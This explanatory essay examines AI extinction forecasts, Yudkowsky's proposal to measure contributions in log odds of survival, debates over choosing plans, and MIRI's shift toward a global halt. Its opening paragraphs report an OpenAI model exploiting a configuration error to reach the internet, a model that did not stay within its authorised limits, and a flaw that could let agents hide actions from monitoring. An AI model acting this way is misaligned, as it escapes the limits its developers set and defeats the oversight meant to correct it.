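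In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

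These managers did not explain the warnings away, so the forecast was too pessimistic about how companies respond to early incidents. It may still be right about the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which a company gets an uncertain warning about a system's intentions, nobody knows how to fix the problem, and competitors are close behind. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had visibly broken rules, and the company had an obvious remedy that took less than two weeks. It repaired the barriers around its models, which is easier than making models that would not try to get past them. The repairs are also partly unconfirmed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

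Yudkowsky also wrote that, in the end, nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. Earlier events can't refute a prediction about the end, but more people are listening than he led readers to expect. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the danger of the company's work, politicians and major news organisations reacted with alarm, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal.

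Yudkowsky's third forecast was that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. This has not been tested, because the pauses were short and partial and the leading companies never stopped together. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, Meta, implied in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a competitor that carries on regardless. But as ETV Bharat reported, he also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which does not fit that picture.

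### Estimates as of October 2026

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky still refuses to give a percentage and points instead to the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 99.99% figure in the debate over deference was Shah's guess.

The 2022 post gave humanity almost no chance overall, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim about what follows if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person can be nearly sure of that claim and still have considerable hope if they think governments may prevent anyone from building it. MIRI also states its researchers' view conditionally, saying that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade would result in an unprecedented catastrophe, and gives no number.

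Soares has given both kinds of estimate. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), he called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds such an AI with anything like current techniques. Asked in October whether humans might be gone in ten years, he put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50%, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. This second estimate is unconditional, so it also includes his view of how likely governments are to stop the race. It leaves much more room for survival, at least within that decade, than the near-zero odds of 2022.

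Other prominent people give lower estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance over the same period above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists views ranging from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% to the claim by Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

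Surveys cover more people but have their own problems. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered all causes, not just AI, and one respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook. Even so, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and only nine people said 70% or more.

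AI researchers in general are less worried. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the median answer to its extinction questions was 5%. International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* cites an AI Impacts finding that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. A median of 5% means at least half the answers were 5% or lower, so the 51% figure must come from a different question or survey.

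Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear doom, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. To address the related worry that unconcerned researchers gave up partway, AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned. That calculation doesn't cover people like Dietterich who never started, and only about one in seven of those invited took part.

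Some critics doubt that these numbers mean much. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that people who predict extinction give few details of how it would happen. Her objection is strongest against precise figures, but it applies to a confident 1% as much as to a high estimate. Anyone deciding what to work on still has to act on a rough estimate.

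People often need only a rough probability of doom to choose an attitude. The mathematician Tim Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute partly because he didn't know how worried to be, and in October 2026 he set out to decide. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, whether from 10% or from 90%. People need a rough probability to know whether the 2022 proposal applies to their situation, but they can find safety work worth doing before they have one.

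## Measuring a contribution in log odds

On Yudkowsky's log-odds scale, a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival contributes one bit. People who use the unit can easily forget that the same number of bits may represent very different increases in the probability of survival.

### From probabilities to bits

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance of survival is odds of 1 to 4, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. If p is the probability of survival, then

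log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Even odds of survival give a log odds of zero, odds of 1 to 4 give −2, and odds of 4 to 1 give +2. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The log odds of doom are the same number with the sign reversed, so lowering them by one bit raises the log odds of survival by one bit.

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, a gain of about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 66.7% moves the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1, which is also a gain of about one bit. Going from 0.1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 999, or almost exactly ten doublings.

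Yudkowsky's shorthand, in which doubling the chance of survival adds one bit, works only when the chance is small. Doubling it from 0.01% to 0.02% adds one bit, but doubling it from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six and adds about 2.6 bits. Doubling it from 50% would make survival certain, which would take infinitely many bits.

A graph of the probability of survival against log odds is the S-shaped curve that Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. Its slope shows how much survival a bit buys. If L is the log odds, then L = log₂(p) − log₂(1 − p), and differentiating with respect to p gives

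dL/dp = (1/ln 2) · (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) = 1 / (p(1 − p) · ln 2)

Inverting this gives the slope of the curve:

dp/dL = p(1 − p) · ln 2

The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where the slope is about 17 percentage points per bit. At 0.1% it is about 0.07 points per bit, roughly 250 times less. The slope changes as the odds improve, so a whole bit gives slightly different figures:

| Chance of survival | Log odds | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
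|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The ten bits between 0.1% and 50% also add unequal amounts to the chance of survival. The first five raise it to about 3%, and the next five raise it to just over 50%. If a year of work adds the same number of bits whatever the current chance of survival, it raises that chance most when the chance is near 50%. Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for having worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely. The assumption that a year always adds the same number of bits could be wrong, though, because the first bits in a neglected field may be much easier to gain than later ones.

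A bit is still worth gaining when the probability of survival is very low. Gowers's calculation valued 0.1 percentage points at more than eight million lives in expectation, so the bit from 0.1% to 0.2% would be worth about that many. On the same figures, the bit from 50% to 66.7% would be worth about 1.3 billion. A probability that starts near zero also has to gain the early bits before it can gain the later ones.

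### Why optimists and pessimists might agree on bits

Paul Christiano, whose alignment schemes the post had dismissed, replied that he disagreed with most of its empirical claims and disliked most of its wording. But he liked valuing actions by how much they reduce the log odds of doom. He thought this was the right way for a pessimist to prepare for good surprises and, tentatively, that it gave people a better feel for the size of an effect. He also expected it to help people with very different views talk to each other, because they could more easily agree that an action reduces doom by one bit than that it cuts doom by 50%.

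Raemon, who had complained about not knowing Yudkowsky's figure, asked what the logarithms added. Christiano answered with an example in which Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. If researchers found a practical way to understand the alien knowledge inside an AI model, and their method suggested how to attack other large problems, Christiano's estimate might fall from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

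In percentage points, the result raises Christiano's estimate of survival ten times as much as Yudkowsky's. It removes half of the risk Christiano sees and about a hundredth of the risk Yudkowsky sees. In log odds, they nearly agree. Christiano's odds of survival go from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a gain of 1.17 bits, and Yudkowsky's go from 1 to 99 to 1 to 49, a gain of 1.01 bits. Christiano concluded that people were confusing how much a result helps to solve the problem with how doomed humanity is anyway, and he thought they mostly disagreed about how doomed humanity is.

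He made up these figures to explain the idea, so they show only that two such people could agree. Yudkowsky might have thought the same result was worth much less than a bit.

Another commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 eliminates nine of ten possibilities, which is log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits of progress. A person who thinks the lock has three dials needs 6.64 more bits, and a person who thinks it has ten needs 29.88 more, but they agree that the first digit gave them 3.32. Someone else made the point without logarithms, using survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that the shore is to the west. They can agree on how far they have swum even if one thinks the shore is a few miles away and another thinks it is a thousand.

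Both comparisons assume that people can recognise progress. The commenter who made the lock comparison suggested that optimists and pessimists might both welcome reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. Their reason was that nobody has to write out the system's goal by hand. But a pessimist could also think that the method mainly teaches systems to look good to their judges and makes developers overconfident. That pessimist would subtract bits for it where an optimist would add them, like a swimmer who thinks the group is heading out to sea.

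Thomas Kwa, another commenter, described a model in which the agreement is exact. Suppose humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows how good the research will turn out to be, but its quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. If the distribution has mean m and spread s, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

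The natural logarithm of the odds is therefore (m − T)/s. Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, or about 1.44/s bits, whatever the value of T. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about T will credit the work with the same number of bits.

The exact agreement comes from the choice of distribution. If quality follows a normal distribution instead, raising the mean by one standard deviation adds 2.4 bits for someone who thinks the threshold is at the current mean and 4.1 bits for someone who thinks it is three standard deviations higher.

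The agreement also weakens if survival requires people to solve several separate problems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Suppose researchers solve one that had a 50% chance of defeating them. For a pessimist who thinks everything else has only a 1% chance of going right, this raises the probability of survival from 0.5% to 1%, a gain of one bit. For an optimist who puts that chance at 90%, it raises the probability from 45% to 90%, a gain of about 3.5 bits. Each digit of the lock likewise multiplies the probability of opening it by ten, but the odds also rise about tenfold only while success is still unlikely.

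Even so, a disagreement between 1 and 3.5 bits is much smaller than one between 0.5 and 45 percentage points. Christiano's case for using bits as a common unit works reasonably well as a rule of thumb, if people agree on whether the work helps at all.

### Why log odds cannot be the final goal

Using log odds as a unit does not commit anyone to maximising them. Vaniver, a commenter, pointed out that people measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. But many readers treated log odds as the goal as well as the unit. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish rejected the talk of dying with dignity as demotivating. He still summarised the post as saying that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and he kept that aim.

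One commenter on the original post called this goal interesting but incoherent. The standard for coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few basic conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the only outcomes are survival and doom, such a person always prefers the option with the higher total probability of survival, whether that probability comes in one step or two.

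The commenter imagined a gamble with an equal chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. Overall, the gamble gives a 0.55% chance, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But the log odds are about −10.0 at 0.1% and −6.6 at 1%, so they average about −8.3, which is lower than the −7.6 or so for a sure 0.5%. A person who maximises average log odds would therefore choose the sure 0.5% and leave humanity less likely to survive. They would even choose a sure 0.32% over the gamble, giving up more than 40% of humanity's chance of survival.

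The ranking also depends on when they take the logarithm. If they first combine the two possibilities into a single probability of 0.55%, they get −7.5, and the gamble ranks higher.

For the same reason, they could refuse useful information. Suppose they believe that humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and they can find out which. If it is 1%, knowing this would let them raise it to 1.5%. Finding out would increase the overall chance of survival from 0.55% to 0.8%. But their expected log odds would fall from −7.5 to −8.0, so they would choose not to know, even though the proposal's advice is to face reality.

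The objection depends on the logarithm being concave, which means that the average of two logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The commenter mistakenly called it convex. Log odds, however, are concave only when the probability is below 50%, and convex above that. There, a person who maximised them would be too willing to gamble, preferring an even gamble between 99% and 99.9%, which averages 99.45%, to a sure 99.5%.

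### The comparison with betting

Yudkowsky replied that raising log odds is a good short-term guide when survival is unlikely, for the same reason that gamblers should bet only a fraction of the money they have set aside for betting. His long-term aim was still to raise the absolute probability of survival.

The usual rule for such bets is the Kelly criterion. On an even-money bet, the gambler stakes a share of their bankroll equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a 75% chance of winning means staking half. People tend to find this reckless, but Putanumonit's *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020) calls it conservative, because it maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll rather than its expected size. By this standard, a person with $1,000 should risk no more than $750 for an equal chance of winning $3,000. Losing would leave them with $250 and winning with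 $4,000, a change of two doublings in either direction.

Yudkowsky's example was a bet with a 51% chance of doubling a gambler's money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. The bet increases the gambler's expected wealth by 2%, but someone who takes it ten times in a row has only about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. The expected gain from one round also doesn't account for the good bets a gambler can no longer make after going bankrupt.

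He gave three conditions for playing this way. People must expect further opportunities to gain log odds. They must not expect opportunities that add a fixed amount of probability regardless of how low the odds are. And the gains must eventually reach the point of diminishing returns, as a gambler's winnings do once he is rich enough to care less about winning more.

The commenter's own gamble shows why the conditions matter. If nobody gets another chance to improve the odds, the gamble is better, with a 0.55% chance of survival against 0.5% for the sure thing. If humanity later gains five more bits either way, the two options are almost level, at 13.8% for the gamble and 13.9% for the sure thing. If it gains ten more bits, the sure thing is much better, at 83.7% against 70.9%. Starting from 1%, ten bits carry humanity onto the flat top of the curve, where some of the advantage from winning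 the gamble is lost.

A few extra bits therefore don't justify the caution unless humanity also has some chance of leaving the bottom of the curve. A small chance of a large improvement is enough, so the caution can still make sense for Yudkowsky, who expected a handful of projects to add a few bits before everyone died. If there is a 1% chance of ten more bits and a 99% chance of none, the sure thing gives about a 1.33% chance of survival and the gamble about 1.25%. Most of humanity's chance of survival then comes from the unlikely case where the ten bits arrive, and the sure thing does better in that case. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle, even though he did not expect one.

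The commenter was not entirely satisfied. Someone who expects to keep gaining log odds should raise their estimate of survival now. A person who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% with everything taken into account cannot also believe there is a 1% chance of later reaching 50%, since that alone would make survival at least 0.5% likely. The bankroll comparison avoids this contradiction only if the starting figure is the chance of survival without later improvements, and few people who quote a P(doom) say whether it takes such improvements into account.

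The commenter still accepted that log odds could be a useful heuristic. Some algorithms solve a puzzle with many constraints by gradually reducing the number they violate, although the puzzle is solved only when they violate none. Designers of game-playing AI sometimes reward it for clearing levels or collecting keys when they want it to finish the game. These substitute targets help because they show progress long before success is close.

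Yudkowsky's reply answers the objection if people use log odds in this limited way. It does not justify log odds as a final goal, and he did not claim it did. He recommended pursuing log odds only until humanity is out of what he called the curve's "basement". People should also stop when no further chances remain. A laboratory making its last decision before running a system that could kill everyone should choose the option with the highest probability of survival, even if it is a gamble.

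### Invented bits and unequal bits

Nobody can observe humanity's log odds, so any estimate of the bits a project added is the difference between two guesses. Raemon had not seen anyone estimate the chances rigorously enough for the mathematics to be useful. Someone with a vague feeling of having helped could call it "half a bit", which would make the feeling sound like a measurement.

Adding up the claims is one way to catch this. If fifty groups each say they have contributed half a bit, they are claiming 25 bits in total, enough to take humanity from a 0.1% chance of survival to more than 99.99%. If the same groups still think doom is likely, they have either exaggerated their contributions or left out a great deal of harm that others did.

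They may also be counting the same bits twice, because Yudkowsky judges work by what would have happened without it. Suppose a warning about a dangerous system adds one bit, but only if one team detects the danger and another persuades the managers to act on it. If either team were missing, humanity would lose the whole bit, so each team can fairly claim it, and their claims add up to two bits.

People can also confuse changes in probability with changes in log odds. In the comments on the post, one reader defended drastic measures that would offer "+1e-5 odds of success", and another asked which kind of change this meant. Raising a probability of 0.001% by 0.001 percentage points adds a full bit to the log odds, while the same increase from 50% adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The second reader also warned that most people misjudge such small gains, and are often wrong even about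 whether the plan helps or harms.

A more serious mistake is to treat every bit as equally valuable. Bits and probabilities rank two plans the same way when the plans' starting point and effects are known, but the choice of unit matters when people are unsure how bad the situation is. An anonymous commenter noted that, in expected-value terms, actions that work if the pessimistic model is wrong deserve extra weight, because humanity would then be nearer the middle of the curve, where it can improve its chances more easily. Counting bits leaves out this extra weight.

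Suppose a person gives 90% credence to a model in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% to one in which the chance is 30%. A project that adds one bit of log odds only if the first model is right raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points. Adding one bit only if the second is right raises it by about 1.6 points, or 18 times as much, even though the person thinks that model is probably false.

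## Choosing plans without assuming that they will work

Because a bit is worth so much more in the milder case, people may be tempted to act as if that case were true. Yudkowsky's 2022 post imagines a questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world and good reasons to think it will fail. The questioner argues that if those reasons are right, everyone will die anyway, so it makes sense to act as if they are wrong.

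The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that a choice matters only in the futures where it changes the outcome. Suppose humanity dies unless one plan works. If the plan can't work, nothing its author does makes any difference, so the author can ignore that possibility and do whatever is best if the plan can work. This reasoning is often sensible. A card player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as if it will be, which players call playing to their outs. Someone trapped by a fire should run for the only exit, even if it is probably locked.

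### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky denied that all the value lies in the futures where one person's scheme works. He expected survival to come, if at all, from a miracle that people were ready to use. Many different strokes of luck could help, but a scheme usually depends on a particular one.

To use invented figures, suppose there are ten possible lucky surprises, each with a 1% chance, and at most one will happen. A plan that raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but only if one particular surprise happens, is worth 0.2 points overall. General preparation that adds 5 points if any of the ten happens is worth 0.5. The plan would be better if the preparation added less than 2 points. Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends on people being able to prepare usefully for surprises they haven't identified, which is difficult to check in advance.

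Yudkowsky also warned that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They meet another unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away as well. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8% for three assumptions and 0.03% for five. He said that if expected utility ever justified such a bet, a person could make only one, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count.

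The limit of one assumption is too simple, since two assumptions with a 60% chance each are safer than one with a 20% chance. One assumption can also make another more likely. If governments come to take the danger seriously, companies probably will too, so multiplying the separate probabilities would make the combination look less likely than it is. People still have to keep count of their assumptions to make either correction.

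Yudkowsky also objected that plans in untested fields should be steeply discounted. He would give even a scheme that looked certain to him only about a 50% chance of working, because he expected plans to fail more often in alignment than in rocket prototyping or computer security. This discount applies to every plan in the field, including the ones he prefers, so it isn't enough by itself to choose between them. It counts most heavily against plans with many steps that all have to succeed.

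Finally, he thought that desperate schemes usually do harm. Their inventors dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, so the flaws remain, and the schemes take money and people away from better work. If he is right, the questioner does have something to lose, because that money and those people might have helped the better work succeed.

### Giving the hopeful case more weight

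Even if these objections are right, the best reason for paying attention to hopeful possibilities still holds. If a person thinks there is a 90% probability that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 30%, a project that adds one bit in either case gets about 95% of its expected value from the 30% case, which the person thinks is probably false.

The milder case is plausible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could. If the person replaced the 30% with this figure and treated takeover as doom, the share would still be about 95%.

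The difference is large enough to change which project the person should choose. A project that adds three bits only in the grim case raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points, while one that adds half a bit only in the milder case raises it by nearly 0.8.

The mistake is to go from giving the hopeful case more weight to believing it. Someone who only gives it more weight still thinks it has a 10% chance, and will change that figure when new evidence arrives. If the figure falls below about 0.6%, most of the value of a bit comes from the grim case. If the hopeful case needs three assumptions to hold, each with a 20% chance, it stays just above this level and supplies about 57% of the value. If it needs five, it supplies only 5%. Someone who believes the hopeful case will not notice this change, because they no longer ask how likely it is.

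People who assume that their plan will work also have no reason to look for its faults, build a backup or tell donors how likely it is to fail. Even a plan that really is humanity's only hope has a better chance if its author knows its weaknesses.

Saving for retirement is an everyday example of planning for survival without expecting it. The money is useful only to people who live to spend it, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years may still have a reason to save in case they survive. Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade. Either choice is compatible with his forecast, depending on how much the money is worth to him now.

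In his post, Yudkowsky objects to believing the hopeful case, but not to giving it more weight when choosing plans. He had reasoned similarly when he worked hardest at the point where he thought effort would help most. But his advice to keep living mentally in the most likely world could lead a careless reader to neglect work that would help only in a less likely one.

### Small chances and the least hopeless plan

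Long before 2022, a reader named Doug told Yudkowsky that the chance of success is small if you continue and zero if you give up. Yudkowsky replied that people say the same about lottery tickets, and that he couldn't recall this argument ever leading to a good idea. He said people typically used it as an excuse not to face the flaws in a plan, and that strategies with a tiny chance of success fail.

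Taken literally, this would also rule out most of what he recommended in 2022. Other readers had already found it too strong. One asked whether the same argument didn't support cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. The reply was that cryonics should work if current beliefs about the brain are correct, so its chance of success isn't small. Another reader cited an estimate of about 23% that the whole process would succeed, allowing for practical problems. A third concluded that Doug was right and that Yudkowsky was wrong, at least as he had worded his claim, but that avoiding plans with a low chance of success is usually a good rule.

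The remark is easier to defend as a warning about plans supported only by the claim that every alternative is hopeless. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be worth pursuing, but people have to compare it with other uses of the same effort, and those who have already decided that nothing else could work tend to skip that comparison.

Soares may have held a stricter view. Raemon recalled him saying roughly that people should give no value to a plan they don't wholeheartedly believe in, and shouldn't settle for the least hopeless one. This is a second-hand account of a view that confused Raemon. Anyone who followed the rule would have a strong motive to talk themselves into believing in a plan, which the 2022 post warns against. MIRI soon had to choose between plans that it expected to fail.

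### What the pessimists recommended instead

Bensinger gave the fullest list of alternatives in his replies to confused readers. He put clear thinking first, both among people worried about AI and in machine learning, where he wanted more researchers to understand the situation. He also wanted people to find out why they disagreed about the risk and resolve the largest disagreements. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think candid conversation made survival more likely, and that this was partly why Yudkowsky had published the post.

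Bensinger still wanted people to try to solve alignment, especially by new methods, even if they started out pessimistic. People who didn't want to do the research could recruit others, such as physicists, who might bring a different perspective. He also advised building capable teams before anyone knew what they would be needed for. These efforts would be useful after many different surprises, whereas a clever scheme depends on a particular one.

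In 2021, Yudkowsky complained that people choose projects they know will succeed and produce a publishable paper, which he thought ruled out all real research from the start. He considered Christiano's ideas wrong, but praised him as one of the few people trying to have fundamental ideas at all, and said that with ten more like him something might go right. Judging plans only by their chance of visible success would exclude such researchers.

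It is hard to tell when the work on this list has failed, because almost any activity can count as improving people's thinking or preparing for the unknown. A clever scheme is easier to judge because its inventor has to say what it is supposed to do.

### MIRI turns to governments

After its research push failed in 2020, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan. In that time it debated with other researchers, supported smaller projects and helped set up a shared office for organisations such as Redwood Research. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main work. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, explained the change in a strategy update for 2024.

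MIRI had lost hope in technical work but gained some in politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which made the time left seem shorter. The public and policymakers were more willing to listen than MIRI had predicted. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine prompted concerned questions at a White House briefing. At a Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their P(doom). Bourgon wrote in a statement to the forum that alignment was probably solvable in principle but might take several generations of research.

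MIRI (2024) said it was increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to stop. It wanted the major powers to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments weren't ready for that, they could build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical tools needed to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. This would be a concrete way to prepare for a surprise. Bourgon thought the groundwork could become useful if an AI disaster short of extinction alarmed people.

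In 2021 Yudkowsky asked what the point of a delay would be if everyone still died at the end. By 2024 he and Soares thought humanity should use the time to stop trying to solve alignment at its current level of intelligence and first make people smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers. The smarter people could then work on alignment. A reader of the update objected that this technology was many decades away. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

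The full plan therefore needs governments to agree, the agreement to last, some form of enhancement to work, and the enhanced people to succeed. If each step had a 20% chance, the whole plan would have a 0.16% chance. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of multiplication. The plan is less fragile than that, because even a ten-year halt would leave time for some other solution to appear. Bourgon wrote that MIRI's policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

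That amounts to choosing the least hopeless plan, which Soares had apparently advised against. The reasoning is still sound if MIRI compared the plans correctly, but people inside and outside the organisation disputed the comparison. One colleague added a dissent to the update, agreeing that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but arguing that research would remain its greater strength. The colleague also expected influencing decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more over the next few years than regulation. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

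MIRI later became more definite about its aim. In its 2024 communications strategy, it called a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, "the most viable path". Its governance team then compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), including a lightly regulated world like today's and one in which countries use sabotage to slow each other down. The team found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every case except an off switch followed by a halt.

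### The book and the campaign

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its endorsers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

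Critics thought MIRI had changed its plan without properly re-examining its forecast. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier wrote that modern AI is completely different from the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, yet his conclusions were the same. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that the type of system had never been central to the argument. MIRI's concern was that any sufficiently powerful AI would be hard to make safe, and he thought systems that developers grow through training were even harder. His reply explains why MIRI kept its conclusion when the technology changed, but it also makes it less clear which developments would lead MIRI to abandon it.

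The campaign was expensive. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than sales brought in, and MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025. At the end of that year it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Its central budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which included most of its governance work. It continued only a small amount of technical alignment research.

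A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what donors had received for such sums. A MIRI employee replied that the organization tries unusual projects that each have a small chance of working, and that many of them fail. The employee considered the book a clear success and thought the failed research push had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing. The reader then asked how MIRI could tell that its successes had achieved anything valuable. The employee said that MIRI's predictions about its own projects seemed fairly accurate, but gave no figures to support this.

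A project can be worth attempting and still fail, and an organisation that attempts unlikely things should expect many failures. But without a record of its predictions, outsiders can't tell whether its failed projects were good bets. MIRI could answer this criticism by publishing its predictions before each project starts.

MIRI did get more money. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports generous donations and a busy spring that included a new daily news service, six governance papers and an article in *The Hill* asking the American government to lead a global halt. The newsletter also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a public forum on the danger in April but said the Senate had not seriously discussed it.

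Opinion moved much further in the autumn. MIRI announced that the global conversation had begun, citing as background Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents with rogue AI, and calls for a possible slowdown from company leaders and more than a thousand employees. MIRI didn't cause the incidents, and they would have alarmed people even without the book. MIRI can fairly claim that it had an explanation, experienced spokespeople and a draft treaty ready when the incidents made people pay attention, though nobody can say how much difference this made.

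In October, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents were trying to stop the shift in opinion by personally attacking anyone associated with AI safety, especially effective altruists. He thought they wanted to turn the issue into a fight between hostile camps. Yudkowsky had worried in 2021 about what a frightened public would do to careful AI projects, but these attacks came from people who wanted to play the danger down.

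In November, MIRI began an advertising campaign that was to include cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. Bourgon said it was meant to show people the risks they were "being signed up for" so that they could refuse. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) liked the idea of an emotional appeal but thought the advertisement would fail with newcomers because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone. In rcc's view, it mainly persuaded viewers that extinction would be bad. Another user thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrusted AI companies.

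By then, MIRI still hadn't secured an international halt to AI development. MIRI says on its website that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that stopping AI development is the only reasonable response. Soares told an interviewer that governments should halt the training of general-purpose AI but allow narrower uses such as cancer research. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he doesn't consider extinction inevitable.

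### Keeping a backup

People who are sure that only a halt can save humanity may neglect what happens without one. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants to keep Plan C as a backup. In Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together while they are ahead of less careful rivals. They use the time for alignment research with their most advanced AIs, and release a system just before the rivals catch up. Alexander considers this dangerous, but can't think of a better plan if nobody can arrange a global pause in time.

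Until about 2023, Alexander wrote, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause once ChatGPT had changed public opinion, but that they have since gone too far and now dismiss Plan C. Some people now want every careful company to stop on its own and every worried employee to resign, whatever the rest of the industry does. Alexander objected that this would sacrifice Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or none. MIRI instead campaigns for a halt that governments impose on everyone.

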